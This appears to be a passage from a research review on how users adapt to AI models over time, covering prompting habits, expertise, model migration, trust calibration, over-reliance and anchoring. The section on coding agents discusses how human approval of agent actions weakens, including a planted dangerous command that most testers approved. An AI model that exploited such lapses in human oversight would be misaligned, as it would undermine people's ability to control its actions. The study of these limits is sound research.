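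Each participant used a single model for less than half an hour, so none experienced an upgrade or had to give up an old habit. The models also had no conversation history or memory, both of which affect an assistant's answers. Nobody seems to have published the same crossed test with everyday prompts to a language model. The closest evidence comes from chat logs, which cover months of ordinary use but usually lack a good measure of quality.

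### How quickly habits settle

Zhu and colleagues studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free chatbot service, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a version of the logs that divides each opening prompt into the request (what the user wants done) and the expression (the words that deliver it, such as "can you" or "I need"). They then counted how many distinct kinds of each a user had tried after a given number of conversations. For users who stayed at least 15 days, the counts closely followed two curves:

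requests ≈ 0.645 i + 0.898

expressions ≈ 1.004 log( i + 0.768 ) + 0.450

where i is the number of conversations so far. By the twentieth conversation, a typical user had made about 14 kinds of request but had phrased them in only three or four ways. Most of the experimenting with wording took place in the first three to five conversations. Different users did not end up with the same wording either, as they would if everyone were discovering one best way to prompt.

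Users also tend to keep their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues call this priming, but these users may have been polite all along. The researchers tried to account for this with a regression that gives each user a personal baseline, but that does not fully solve the problem, because whether someone said "please" early on is also constant for each user. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes.

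Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, examined whether users' results improve over time. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months so that most of the sample would be new. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Average sentence length rose by 6 to 10%, and the share of conversations in which the user completed their task rose by 0 to 2%. Light and heavy users differed from the start, by about ten times as much as these changes.

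Copilot's users as a whole changed much more than individual users did. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced most of this shift to newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users as soon as they arrived, rather than to people learning to bring the assistant harder work.

Their measure of completion is weak. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the task in each conversation had been completed, and two people who labelled a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Conversations marked incomplete often contained no real task, as when the user typed only "Hi". The measure could also miss real improvement, for instance if users got better answers to tasks that would have counted as completed anyway, and the averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. Still, the study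 compares people with their own earlier behaviour, which few others do at this scale.

The range of tasks changed more than the results. Hicke and Tomlinson found that from the first quarter to the last, Copilot users cut the number of different purposes and subjects they brought to the assistant by roughly 10 to 30%. Zhu and colleagues found that users kept making new kinds of request, but the two studies count different things. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine broad purposes and thirty subjects and counted how many each person used in each period. Zhu and colleagues counted every request whose text differed enough from the earlier ones, so a user who asked for a new program every day would keep adding to their count without adding to Hicke and Tomlinson's. The populations also differ. When Hicke and Tomlinson applied their method to a later release of the logs behind Zhu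 and colleagues' study, the lighter users broadened their range and the heaviest showed no significant change.

Ines stopped asking for freight forecasts because they had gone badly. It is unknown whether the Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks for the same reason. They may have had fewer things to try once the novelty wore off. The reason matters when judging a model by its logs, because tasks that users have given up on no longer appear there (see "Whether users' adaptation hides model failures in evaluations").

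### Whether experienced users have learned or were different from the start

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, reported more encouraging figures in *Learning curves* (2026). Its researchers sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the longer-standing users. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared conversations about the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when they also controlled for the model, type of use and country.

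Longer-standing users were also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for their jobs, and they more often worked through a task with it step by step instead of handing the whole thing over. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users were more common among people asking for haikus, sports scores or party food. As a group, longer-standing users spread their conversations over slightly more tasks, with the ten most common making up 20.7% of the total, compared with 22.2% for newer users. This is consistent with the narrowing on Copilot, because a group can cover many tasks even if each member has settled on a few.

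Anthropic's researchers suggest that people may learn by doing. They also note that early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, and that people who got poor results may have left. Controlling for the task doesn't rule out these other two explanations, because two people asking for the same financial analysis can still differ in ability or in how likely they are to quit.

Longer-standing users could have a higher average success rate than new users simply because less successful users quit. In an invented example, 100 people sign up, 50 of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and 50 in 60%. Over six months, 5 of the first group and 35 of the second leave. If everyone uses the assistant equally often, the remaining 60 people average 75%, compared with 70% for a new intake with the original mix, although no individual's success rate has changed. Prompting habits may also be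 related to who leaves, since Zhu and colleagues found that people who varied their wording more in their first few conversations kept using the service longer.

The gap is also harder to interpret because Claude judged which conversations succeeded. As the Copilot labels showed, success is easier to recognise when a conversation has a clear goal, and experienced users may state their goals more clearly. If so, part of the gap would come from how easily Claude could recognise their successes. Clearer goals may also produce better answers, and we cannot tell from the transcripts alone how much each effect contributes.

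The Copilot results make it likely that differences between people account for much of Anthropic's gap, because heavy Copilot users were ahead from their first days and improved little. But those results come from another product and from 2024, when models were much weaker, and frequent use is not the same as long tenure. The DALL-E experiment shows that people can learn something useful about a model within half an hour, at least when they have a clear target and money at stake. It seems doubtful that ordinary users keep learning for months. To settle this for Claude, researchers would have to follow the same accounts from signup, including those that later became inactive.

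### What users know about the task

Some apparent skill at prompting may be knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that reads files, writes programs and runs commands. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating does not depend on how long the user has used the product. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts and notice the case it gets wrong.

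The strictest measure of the outcome was verified success, which required that Claude judge the session successful and that the session contain at least one hard sign of success, such as a passed test, saved work that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions rated as novice reached it 15% of the time, and those rated intermediate or higher reached it 28 to 33% of the time. Most of the difference was therefore between knowing very little and knowing a reasonable amount. The comparison is between sessions of the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, with users from the same broad occupational group.

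Expertise also mattered in sessions where something went wrong, for example when a program produced errors or the user complained about the result. Novices still reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, compared with 15% for experts. They reached at least partial success in 60%, compared with about 80% for users at the intermediate level and above. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7%. A novice may know only that an answer failed, while someone who knows the task can often see what is wrong and explain it, so their next request has a better chance of working.

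The ratings of expertise and success are partly circular, though, because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look less expert, and a user who confirms results clearly could score higher on both measures. Occupation, which Claude inferred separately, made less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

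The agent also took more actions per prompt for experts, about 12 compared with 5 for novices. Ines's knowledge of bookkeeping may therefore help her more than her trick with the column names, and she will still have it when the provider changes the model. The section "How trust and reliance change with repeated use" covers how closely people check the agent's actions.

### What happens to habits when the model is replaced

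Zhu and colleagues found 246 people in their logs who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when the service began to offer it. These users' wording had settled by the end of their time with GPT-3.5, but their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from their last prompts to GPT-3.5 about as much as a new user's early prompts differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues take this as a return to experimenting. However, the prompts on either side of the switch may have been written further apart in time than the prompts compared within one model, which could explain some of the difference. These users had also chosen to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task in mind. The logs don't show whether the new wording worked any better.

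Companies face a similar problem when a provider withdraws a model they have built a product on. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint's system uses a set of documents to answer questions, handles 5.3 million chats a month, and relied on a long prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. The team tried that prompt on eleven other models.

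The team dropped two of the models because they could not reliably produce the output format the product needed. Another model had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt. Six of the remaining nine models were clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets. One of the six, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, beat it by nearly 5 percentage points on each.

The team then tried to improve the results by adapting the prompt to Nova 2 Lite, both by hand, following the provider's advice, and with two automatic tools. No version was clearly better across both test sets. One tool's prompt lowered accuracy on one set by about 3 points. The other tool's prompts did well on the company's own questions, partly because they made the model answer "I don't know" more often, but did not improve results on the other set. Casey and colleagues conclude that the original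 prompt "generalizes surprisingly well", though their tests were small and might have missed modest gains.

This fits the DALL-E results better than it may seem to, because the old prompts there also did better on the new model than on the old one, and adapting them brought a further gain. Casey and colleagues looked for such a gain and did not clearly find one. Rewriting their prompt may have added little because it gave detailed instructions for a narrow job and had been through two years of commercial use, while the prompts in the DALL-E experiment were a few minutes old.

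*Prompt Migration* (2025) takes the opposite view, that prompts need adapting because model behaviour is changing. Its evidence includes the prompting guides for newer models, which recommend more explicit instructions and carefully chosen examples. These guides show that providers expect different prompts to work best, but not how much users lose by keeping their old ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) warned that people who fit their prompts too closely to one model version may find it harder to adjust to the next, but they did not test this.

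For someone like Ines, the most likely problem is that a habit that depends on format suddenly stops working, as happened with the models that Verint rejected. She could sensibly start by adding an example of the table she wants, since examples of correct output fixed a similar problem in the model that Verint chose as its main replacement. She may find it harder to notice tasks that she could now take up again, such as freight forecasting, because she can see her old table prompt fail but has no reminder to try another forecast.

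### Learning to lead or yield in conversation

In a long conversation, users also learn how much to let the assistant steer. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk with a companion chatbot called Day for about a month, then interviewed them. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 under one of two hidden sets of instructions. One told it to stay on a topic and keep asking about it, and the other told it to get "bored" and change the subject. The researchers switched the instructions on fixed dates, so 18 participants used both versions without knowing it. Before each session, a second model read all of the participant's earlier conversations and wrote Day a profile of the participant and a set of goals, so Day could adapt to the user from one session to the next.

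Half of the participants tested Day, for example by trying to catch it in factual errors or by telling it an absurd story to see whether it would object. Twelve described changing their behaviour in response to Day's. Some of them took control of the conversation. One participant, tired of being interviewed, began asking the questions, and Day went along with it. Another answered every question with a question, "so that he would work for me, not me for him".

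Other participants adjusted to Day. One stopped baiting it because it felt like being mean to someone, and another changed course after Day wrote that it had feelings. Seven simplified what they wrote or changed the subject when Day seemed confused, and 13 became more open when it remembered details about them. Taking the lead and adjusting to the assistant can each help or hurt, depending on the purpose. A user who takes the lead can get an assistant back to the task, but one who simplifies everything may leave out details it needs.

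Participants gave these accounts afterwards, while looking through their transcripts with a researcher. Most were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. Day was also instructed to present itself as human, which most work assistants don't do. Yun and colleagues report how many people described a change, but not how anyone's behaviour changed from week to week. They could use the transcripts to count who introduced each new topic in each session. This would show whether users took the lead more often as the month went on, and whether that changed when the hidden instructions did.

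## How trust and reliance change with repeated use

In January Ines recalculated every figure, but by March she had stopped recalculating the VAT. Researchers can measure a change like this by asking people how much they trust an assistant, or by tracking which of its answers they accept, edit or reject. Asking is easier, and the trials that have followed people for days or weeks have mostly collected trust ratings.

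### Within one writing session

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, had 302 native English speakers write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text editor. Before each new request, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task and how confident they were that they could finish it on their own (self-efficacy). On average, trust rose by 0.14 points per turn and self-efficacy fell by 0.16.

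Participants made fewer than five requests on average, so the typical change over a whole essay was less than a point, and it varied between participants. The researchers counted trust or self-efficacy as changed only if the last rating differed from the first by at least two points. By that rule, trust rose for 16% of participants and self-efficacy fell for 27.5%. Another 11% lost at least two points of self-efficacy and then recovered. Trust rose mostly among people who started with less of it, but this is partly because of the scale. Someone who starts at 6 out of 7 cannot go up by two points, and the people whose trust stayed stable started at almost exactly 6 on average.

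People who lost confidence also asked the model for direct edits more often than people whose confidence held, and they more often went from a draft to an edit and then to another edit. Those who regained confidence asked for feedback on their own text more often than those who did not. Park and colleagues found that the finished essays of people who had lost confidence shared more wording and ideas with the model's replies than the essays of people whose confidence had held. The people who had lost confidence also felt less like the author and less in control.

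People whose trust in the model rose asked for more background information, but their essays were no closer to the model's text than anyone else's. In this experiment, handing over the writing was more closely associated with a loss of self-confidence than with increased trust in the model.

It is unclear whether asking for edits undermines writers' confidence or whether writers who feel stuck ask for edits. Nobody wrote the essay without a model, so timed writing itself may have caused part of the fall in confidence. The ratings also do not show whether the model deserved the extra trust, because an essay has no single right answer.

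### Over five days of advice

A change that appears within half an hour may not last until the next day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for changes that build up from day to day. Participants talked with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days, about set relationship topics such as personal boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants without telling them which. The control assistant started fresh every day. The memory assistant received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey assistant received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the results cover 992 of them.

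In all three groups, people rated the assistant as more competent and more useful over the five days. They also felt closer to it and became more willing to act on its advice. The changes were small. Willingness rose by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a point in total, and closeness rose by 0.15 points per session. Ratings of how appropriately the assistant behaved stayed flat, so participants were not just giving higher marks to everything.

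Personalisation made little difference to any of this. People rated the memory and survey assistants as much more personalised than the control, but they didn't grow closer to them, or come to think them more competent or useful, any faster. However, after the first session, people with a personalised assistant were less willing to act on its advice than those with the control, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. The memory assistant had nothing to remember yet, and Akbulut and colleagues think the difference may come from the instructions to personalise, which both assistants had from the start. Jain and colleagues had a similar suspicion about the sycophancy they found with memory profiles. In the survey group, the gap had shrunk by about half by the fifth day.

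There was one hint of mutual adaptation. Participants in every group revealed more about themselves each day, but the number of personal statements rose faster with the memory assistant, which would then have had more to draw on the next day. The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. The memory group also did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did.

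The trial measured over-reliance with a puzzle after the last session. Participants had to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip, and could open a box of suggestions from the assistant, some of which were impossible. They expected 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if the whole list was valid, so they stood to lose money by accepting an impossible suggestion, though everyone was eventually paid the full amount. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones, but accepting those was not a mistake. Because participants did the puzzle only once, the result cannot show whether five days of use made anyone less careful.

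Before and after the study, participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking different people for personal advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell in the control and memory groups. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, although only the difference for experts was still significant after correction. The researchers suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the three kinds of people. This comparison is weaker than it looks because participants were comparing acquaintances and experts in general with a specific chatbot that they had just used for five days and had chosen to keep using.

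All three groups used an assistant, so the trial compares kinds of assistant and does not isolate the effect of using one. Thinking about difficult relationships for five days could make people warier of asking their friends for advice, with or without a chatbot. The ratings could have risen partly because participants grew more familiar with the daily task. A fourth group that wrote about the same topics without AI would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of the assistant.

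### Over three and four weeks

Two longer trials give less reason to expect trust to keep rising. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks, each group with a different version of GPT-4o. One version affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The fourth group had no assistant.

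Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only how understood they felt rose over the three weeks. It rose with the affirming and neutral versions of the assistant. Neither version remembered earlier conversations, so the change probably came from the users. People were more willing to act on the affirming version's advice than on the others', but this willingness did not grow. Each week they also rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the assistant and to people close to them. Compared with the neutral version, the affirming one narrowed the gap between these two ratings by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that appeared early and lasted.

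The group without AI only partly fills the gap in the DeepMind trial. Its members answered the first and last surveys and had no study tasks in between, so the group controls for the passage of time but not for the effect of spending three weeks thinking about one's problems.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of these trials, in which 2,028 UK adults talked with an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model, Llama 3.1 70B, warmer or colder by altering its internal activations, and randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy. They measured reliance with weekly questions about acting on the assistant's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions.

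The warmer versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones. The subject of the conversations mattered more. People who talked about personal matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than people who talked about policy in the first week, and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. Over the same month, their helpfulness ratings for the conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to the policy group's. Growing trust does not explain this pattern. The reliance score may partly reflect attachment, since it includes wanting to talk to the assistant. The reliance gap could also have widened because the policy group came to rely on the assistant less.

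As in the DeepMind trial, giving the assistant access to earlier conversations had little effect on most of these ratings, even though participants clearly noticed it. Results differ on whether ratings rise with use. Usefulness ratings rose over five days in the DeepMind trial, while Kirk and colleagues found that helpfulness ratings were broadly stable over a month, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants did not become more willing to act on advice. The early increase may level off after about a week, but the trials also used different models, topics and questions, and none was designed to test this explanation.

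### When more trust is a mistake

Ines's growing trust in the VAT figures was a mistake only if it went beyond their reliability. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the assistant is right. If people state their trust as a probability, researchers can calculate a calibration gap:

gap = average stated probability that an answer is right − share of answers that are right

Suppose that 95% of the VAT figures are right. If Ines put the chance of a figure being right at 60% in January and 93% in March, her trust rose and became more accurate, as the gap between her estimate and the actual rate went from −35 points to −2. If she also gives 93% for exchange rates, of which only 75% are right, her gap there is +18 points. Researchers need to calculate the gap for each kind of task, because an average over all of them could hide too much trust in one and too little in another.

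They can also measure calibration by what people do:

over-reliance = P( user accepts the answer | the answer is wrong )

under-reliance = P( user rejects the answer | the answer is right )

A user who accepts every answer accepts all the wrong ones and rejects none of the correct ones. Users who have learned where the assistant fails make few mistakes of either kind. Accepting some answers unchecked can still be reasonable when checking would take longer than fixing an error.

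Both measures require knowing which answers are wrong, so researchers use questions with known answers or insert errors deliberately. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular accuracy, and relationship advice seldom has a known correct answer. The ratings in the writing study and the three trials therefore show how trust changed, but not whether it became better or worse calibrated.

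Experience improves calibration only if users find out about the errors. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, interviewed a postgraduate who had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. He stopped trusting it for complex work, which a student who never checked the references would have had no reason to do. In their survey of 115 students in Edinburgh, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the rest. Frequent use may have increased their trust, or they may have used it more because they already trusted it. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. The survey did not test anyone's judgement against real answers, so this could reflect better calibration or just more caution.

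Trust can also stay too low, as may have happened with Ines's freight forecasts after the June release. A poor start can have a similar effect (see "How an assistant's answers anchor users' judgements").

### Coding agents over months of use

Coding agents make it possible to observe reliance directly, because the software records what users allow. When Anthropic studied its agent Claude Code, the default was to ask permission before each action. Users could switch to approving everything automatically, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced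 users. (A turn here is the agent's work between a request and the point where it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users may be supervising better, because they focus their attention where it is needed.

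The same figures could also mean that experienced users check less. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. After switching to auto-approval, they have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even while attention falls. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

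Selection also makes the comparison harder, because people who reached 750 sessions may have wanted more automation from the beginning. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Reaching 750 sessions in that time meant averaging about five a day, which most newcomers will never do.

Other data from Anthropic partly support each reading. Users seem to concentrate on the larger decisions, which supports the better-supervision reading. In Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

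Most permission requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers were also working on a project that was not theirs, and those who saw the command late in a session were different people from those who saw it early. Even so, the results suggest that repeated approval can become a habit within a single session.

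They also complicate the case against experienced users. If approving each action catches so few dangerous commands, a person who gives it up may lose little protection. The question is then whether watching and interrupting catches more. The overall interruption rate cannot answer that. If 10% of turns contain a harmful action, a user who interrupts 9% of turns could be stopping nearly all of them or none. It would take data on which actions were harmful:

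| As a user gains experience | If supervision is better targeted | If the user checks less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions the user stops | steady or rising | falling |
| Share of harmless actions the user stops | falling | falling |
| Delay before the user stops a harmful action | steady or shorter | longer |

Researchers could get these figures by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions at random points in real sessions, with users' consent, and following the same accounts from signup. They would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and record who was using auto-approval. Software may also be a favourable case, because users can run a program to see whether it works. Ines has no equivalent test for a freight forecast. (For what happens to errors that nobody checks for, see "Whether users' adaptation hides model failures in evaluations".)

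Researchers can no longer repeat the February comparison under the same conditions, because in August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. New users may not see the permission requests that earlier users learned to skip.

### What people can do without the assistant

Even well-calibrated reliance can be harmful if people get worse at doing the work themselves. Self-efficacy ratings do not measure this, because people can misjudge their own skill. A better test is to take the assistant away and compare people's unaided work with that of a group who never had it.

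*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used GPT-4 through an interface like ChatGPT's, a second used a version set up to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% compared with the third group, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without an assistant. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the third group.

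In the maths experiment, the students with the ordinary chatbot performed worse but did not think they had learned less. In the writing study, people's confidence in themselves fell, but nobody tested whether their ability did too. The difference between the two chatbots suggests that the harm depends on how people use the help, which fits the contrast Park and colleagues found between asking for edits and asking for feedback.

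These students were still learning the material, so the experiment shows that an assistant can interfere with learning a skill, but not that people lose a skill they already have. To test for that loss, researchers would have to ask bookkeepers like Ines to work out a month's VAT by hand before they started using an assistant and again after six months, then compare the change with that of bookkeepers who had kept working without one.

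## How an assistant's answers anchor users' judgements

An assistant's answer can influence a user who has not decided to trust it, because the first figure a person sees affects their later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with a wheel of fortune. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. According to Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 45% among people whose wheel showed 65, and 25% among those whose wheel showed 10.

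Anchoring by an assistant is harder to identify than anchoring by the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where the number spun influenced people's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. That number contained no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had was an error. An assistant's answer usually does contain information, so a user who moves towards it may be right to do so.

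### Two measures

The anchoring index compares people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the two groups' estimates were as far apart as their anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman, who introduced the index in 1995, set their anchors near the 15th and 85th percentiles of the guesses people make without an anchor. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) uses 20 of their questions to test anchoring in language models.

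Weight of advice measures how far one person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ines expects a shipment to take 40 days, the assistant tells her 80, and she settles on 60. Her weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the assistant's. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so researchers leave those cases out.

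Giving the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.5 is sensible if Ines and the assistant are about equally accurate and tend to make different errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average, they gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.51. Whether that was too much depends on how accurate the AI was. Its influence seemed to grow under time pressure, which is harder to justify because a deadline does not make the AI's estimate more accurate.

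Weight of advice also requires a first estimate, and many users don't have one. If Ines asks what a fair warehouse rent would be before she has a figure in mind, nobody can calculate how far the answer moved her. Researchers would have to randomly give similar users different answers and compare their estimates, as they do when calculating the anchoring index.

### Whether the user or the assistant answers first

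A user who sees the assistant's answer first may never find out what they would have concluded alone. A user who decides on an answer first can notice a disagreement and look into it, although their own answer may also anchor them. Keeping that answer out of the conversation is safer, because models tend to shift towards an answer the user has stated (see "How the assistant's answers change with conversation length and memory").

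In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order using AI summaries of Amazon reviews. Their 278 participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, and again after reading each of two sources, an AI summary and four customer reviews. The researchers randomised which source came first, and made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements.

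On average, the summary moved people's attitudes to the product by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Most of the order effect came from negative summaries. In the regression estimates, a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, while a positive one moved them by only 0.3 and 0.2. The sellers' descriptions may already have made people favourable, which would leave less room for a positive summary to improve their attitudes.

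Wang and colleagues attribute the order effect to anchoring, but people could also be responding reasonably. They learn less from a summary once they have read some of the reviews, and those who notice that it contradicts the reviews have reason to discount it. Either way, a shop that puts the summary at the top gives it more influence, particularly over customers who read no further.

Placement mattered less in a larger experiment on search pages. Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health topics (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Including an AI summary moved attitudes towards the summary's stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top added 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but did not significantly change what people intended to do or which policies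 they supported. Participants could see the whole page in both versions, so this was a weaker test of order than an experiment in which people give a judgement after one source and before seeing the next.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use an assistant during a longer task. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the water supply. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision, using seven documents of mixed reliability. An assistant running on GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents, but some participants had it for only part of the time. The essay score mainly counts valid arguments and references to the documents, with deductions for fabrications and other faults.

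| When the assistant was available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the assistant from the start did significantly better than the group that got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, although no single difference between the four 30-minute groups was significant. The overall reversal has stronger support, because the effect of when people got the assistant differed significantly between the two time limits.

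People with early access and 30 minutes spent the last 20 without the assistant, but seem to have gained little from them. Compared with the early-access group that had 10 minutes, they included only 0.28 more arguments that were absent from the assistant's replies. Among people with late access, the extra time added 1.80 such arguments. The assistant's replies may have fixed the early group's idea of what the essay should contain. These participants may also have felt the job was mostly done, or known the documents less well. Even with the longer time, they went back to few additional documents while writing.

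### How a slight bias spread from people to an AI and on to other people

A user who sees many answers from the same system may also learn its errors and repeat them in new cases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants.

In the first, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The bias was largest in their first block of trials, at 56.7%, and then mostly disappeared.

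The researchers trained a neural network on all 5,000 of these judgements, and it classified 65.3% of new sets of faces as "more sad". It had not exaggerated the sadness when they trained it on correct labels, so the amplification came from the human judgements, which were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. When labels are inconsistent, a network can't predict them well from the faces, and it can reduce its errors by choosing the more common label more often. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training networks on two artificial versions of the labels, each with 53% of the sets marked as sad. The network trained on nearly correct labels reproduced the 3-point bias, while the one trained on random labels classified every set as sad.

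Fifty new people then judged the faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the cases where the two answers differed. Their initial answers also became more biased, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same face, so they had learned its bias from earlier trials.

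Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants to find out whether people would pass on a bias in the same way. These people saw the first group's judgements and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people who saw their answers did not become more biased. Two further groups received false information about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

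| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first and last blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | No significant rise (average 51.5%) |

People's decisions to change their answer after seeing another one depended mostly on whether they believed the other answer came from an AI. The bias they learned over time depended both on how the answers were labelled and on the answers themselves. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones and probably more consistent, which would make the bias easier to learn.

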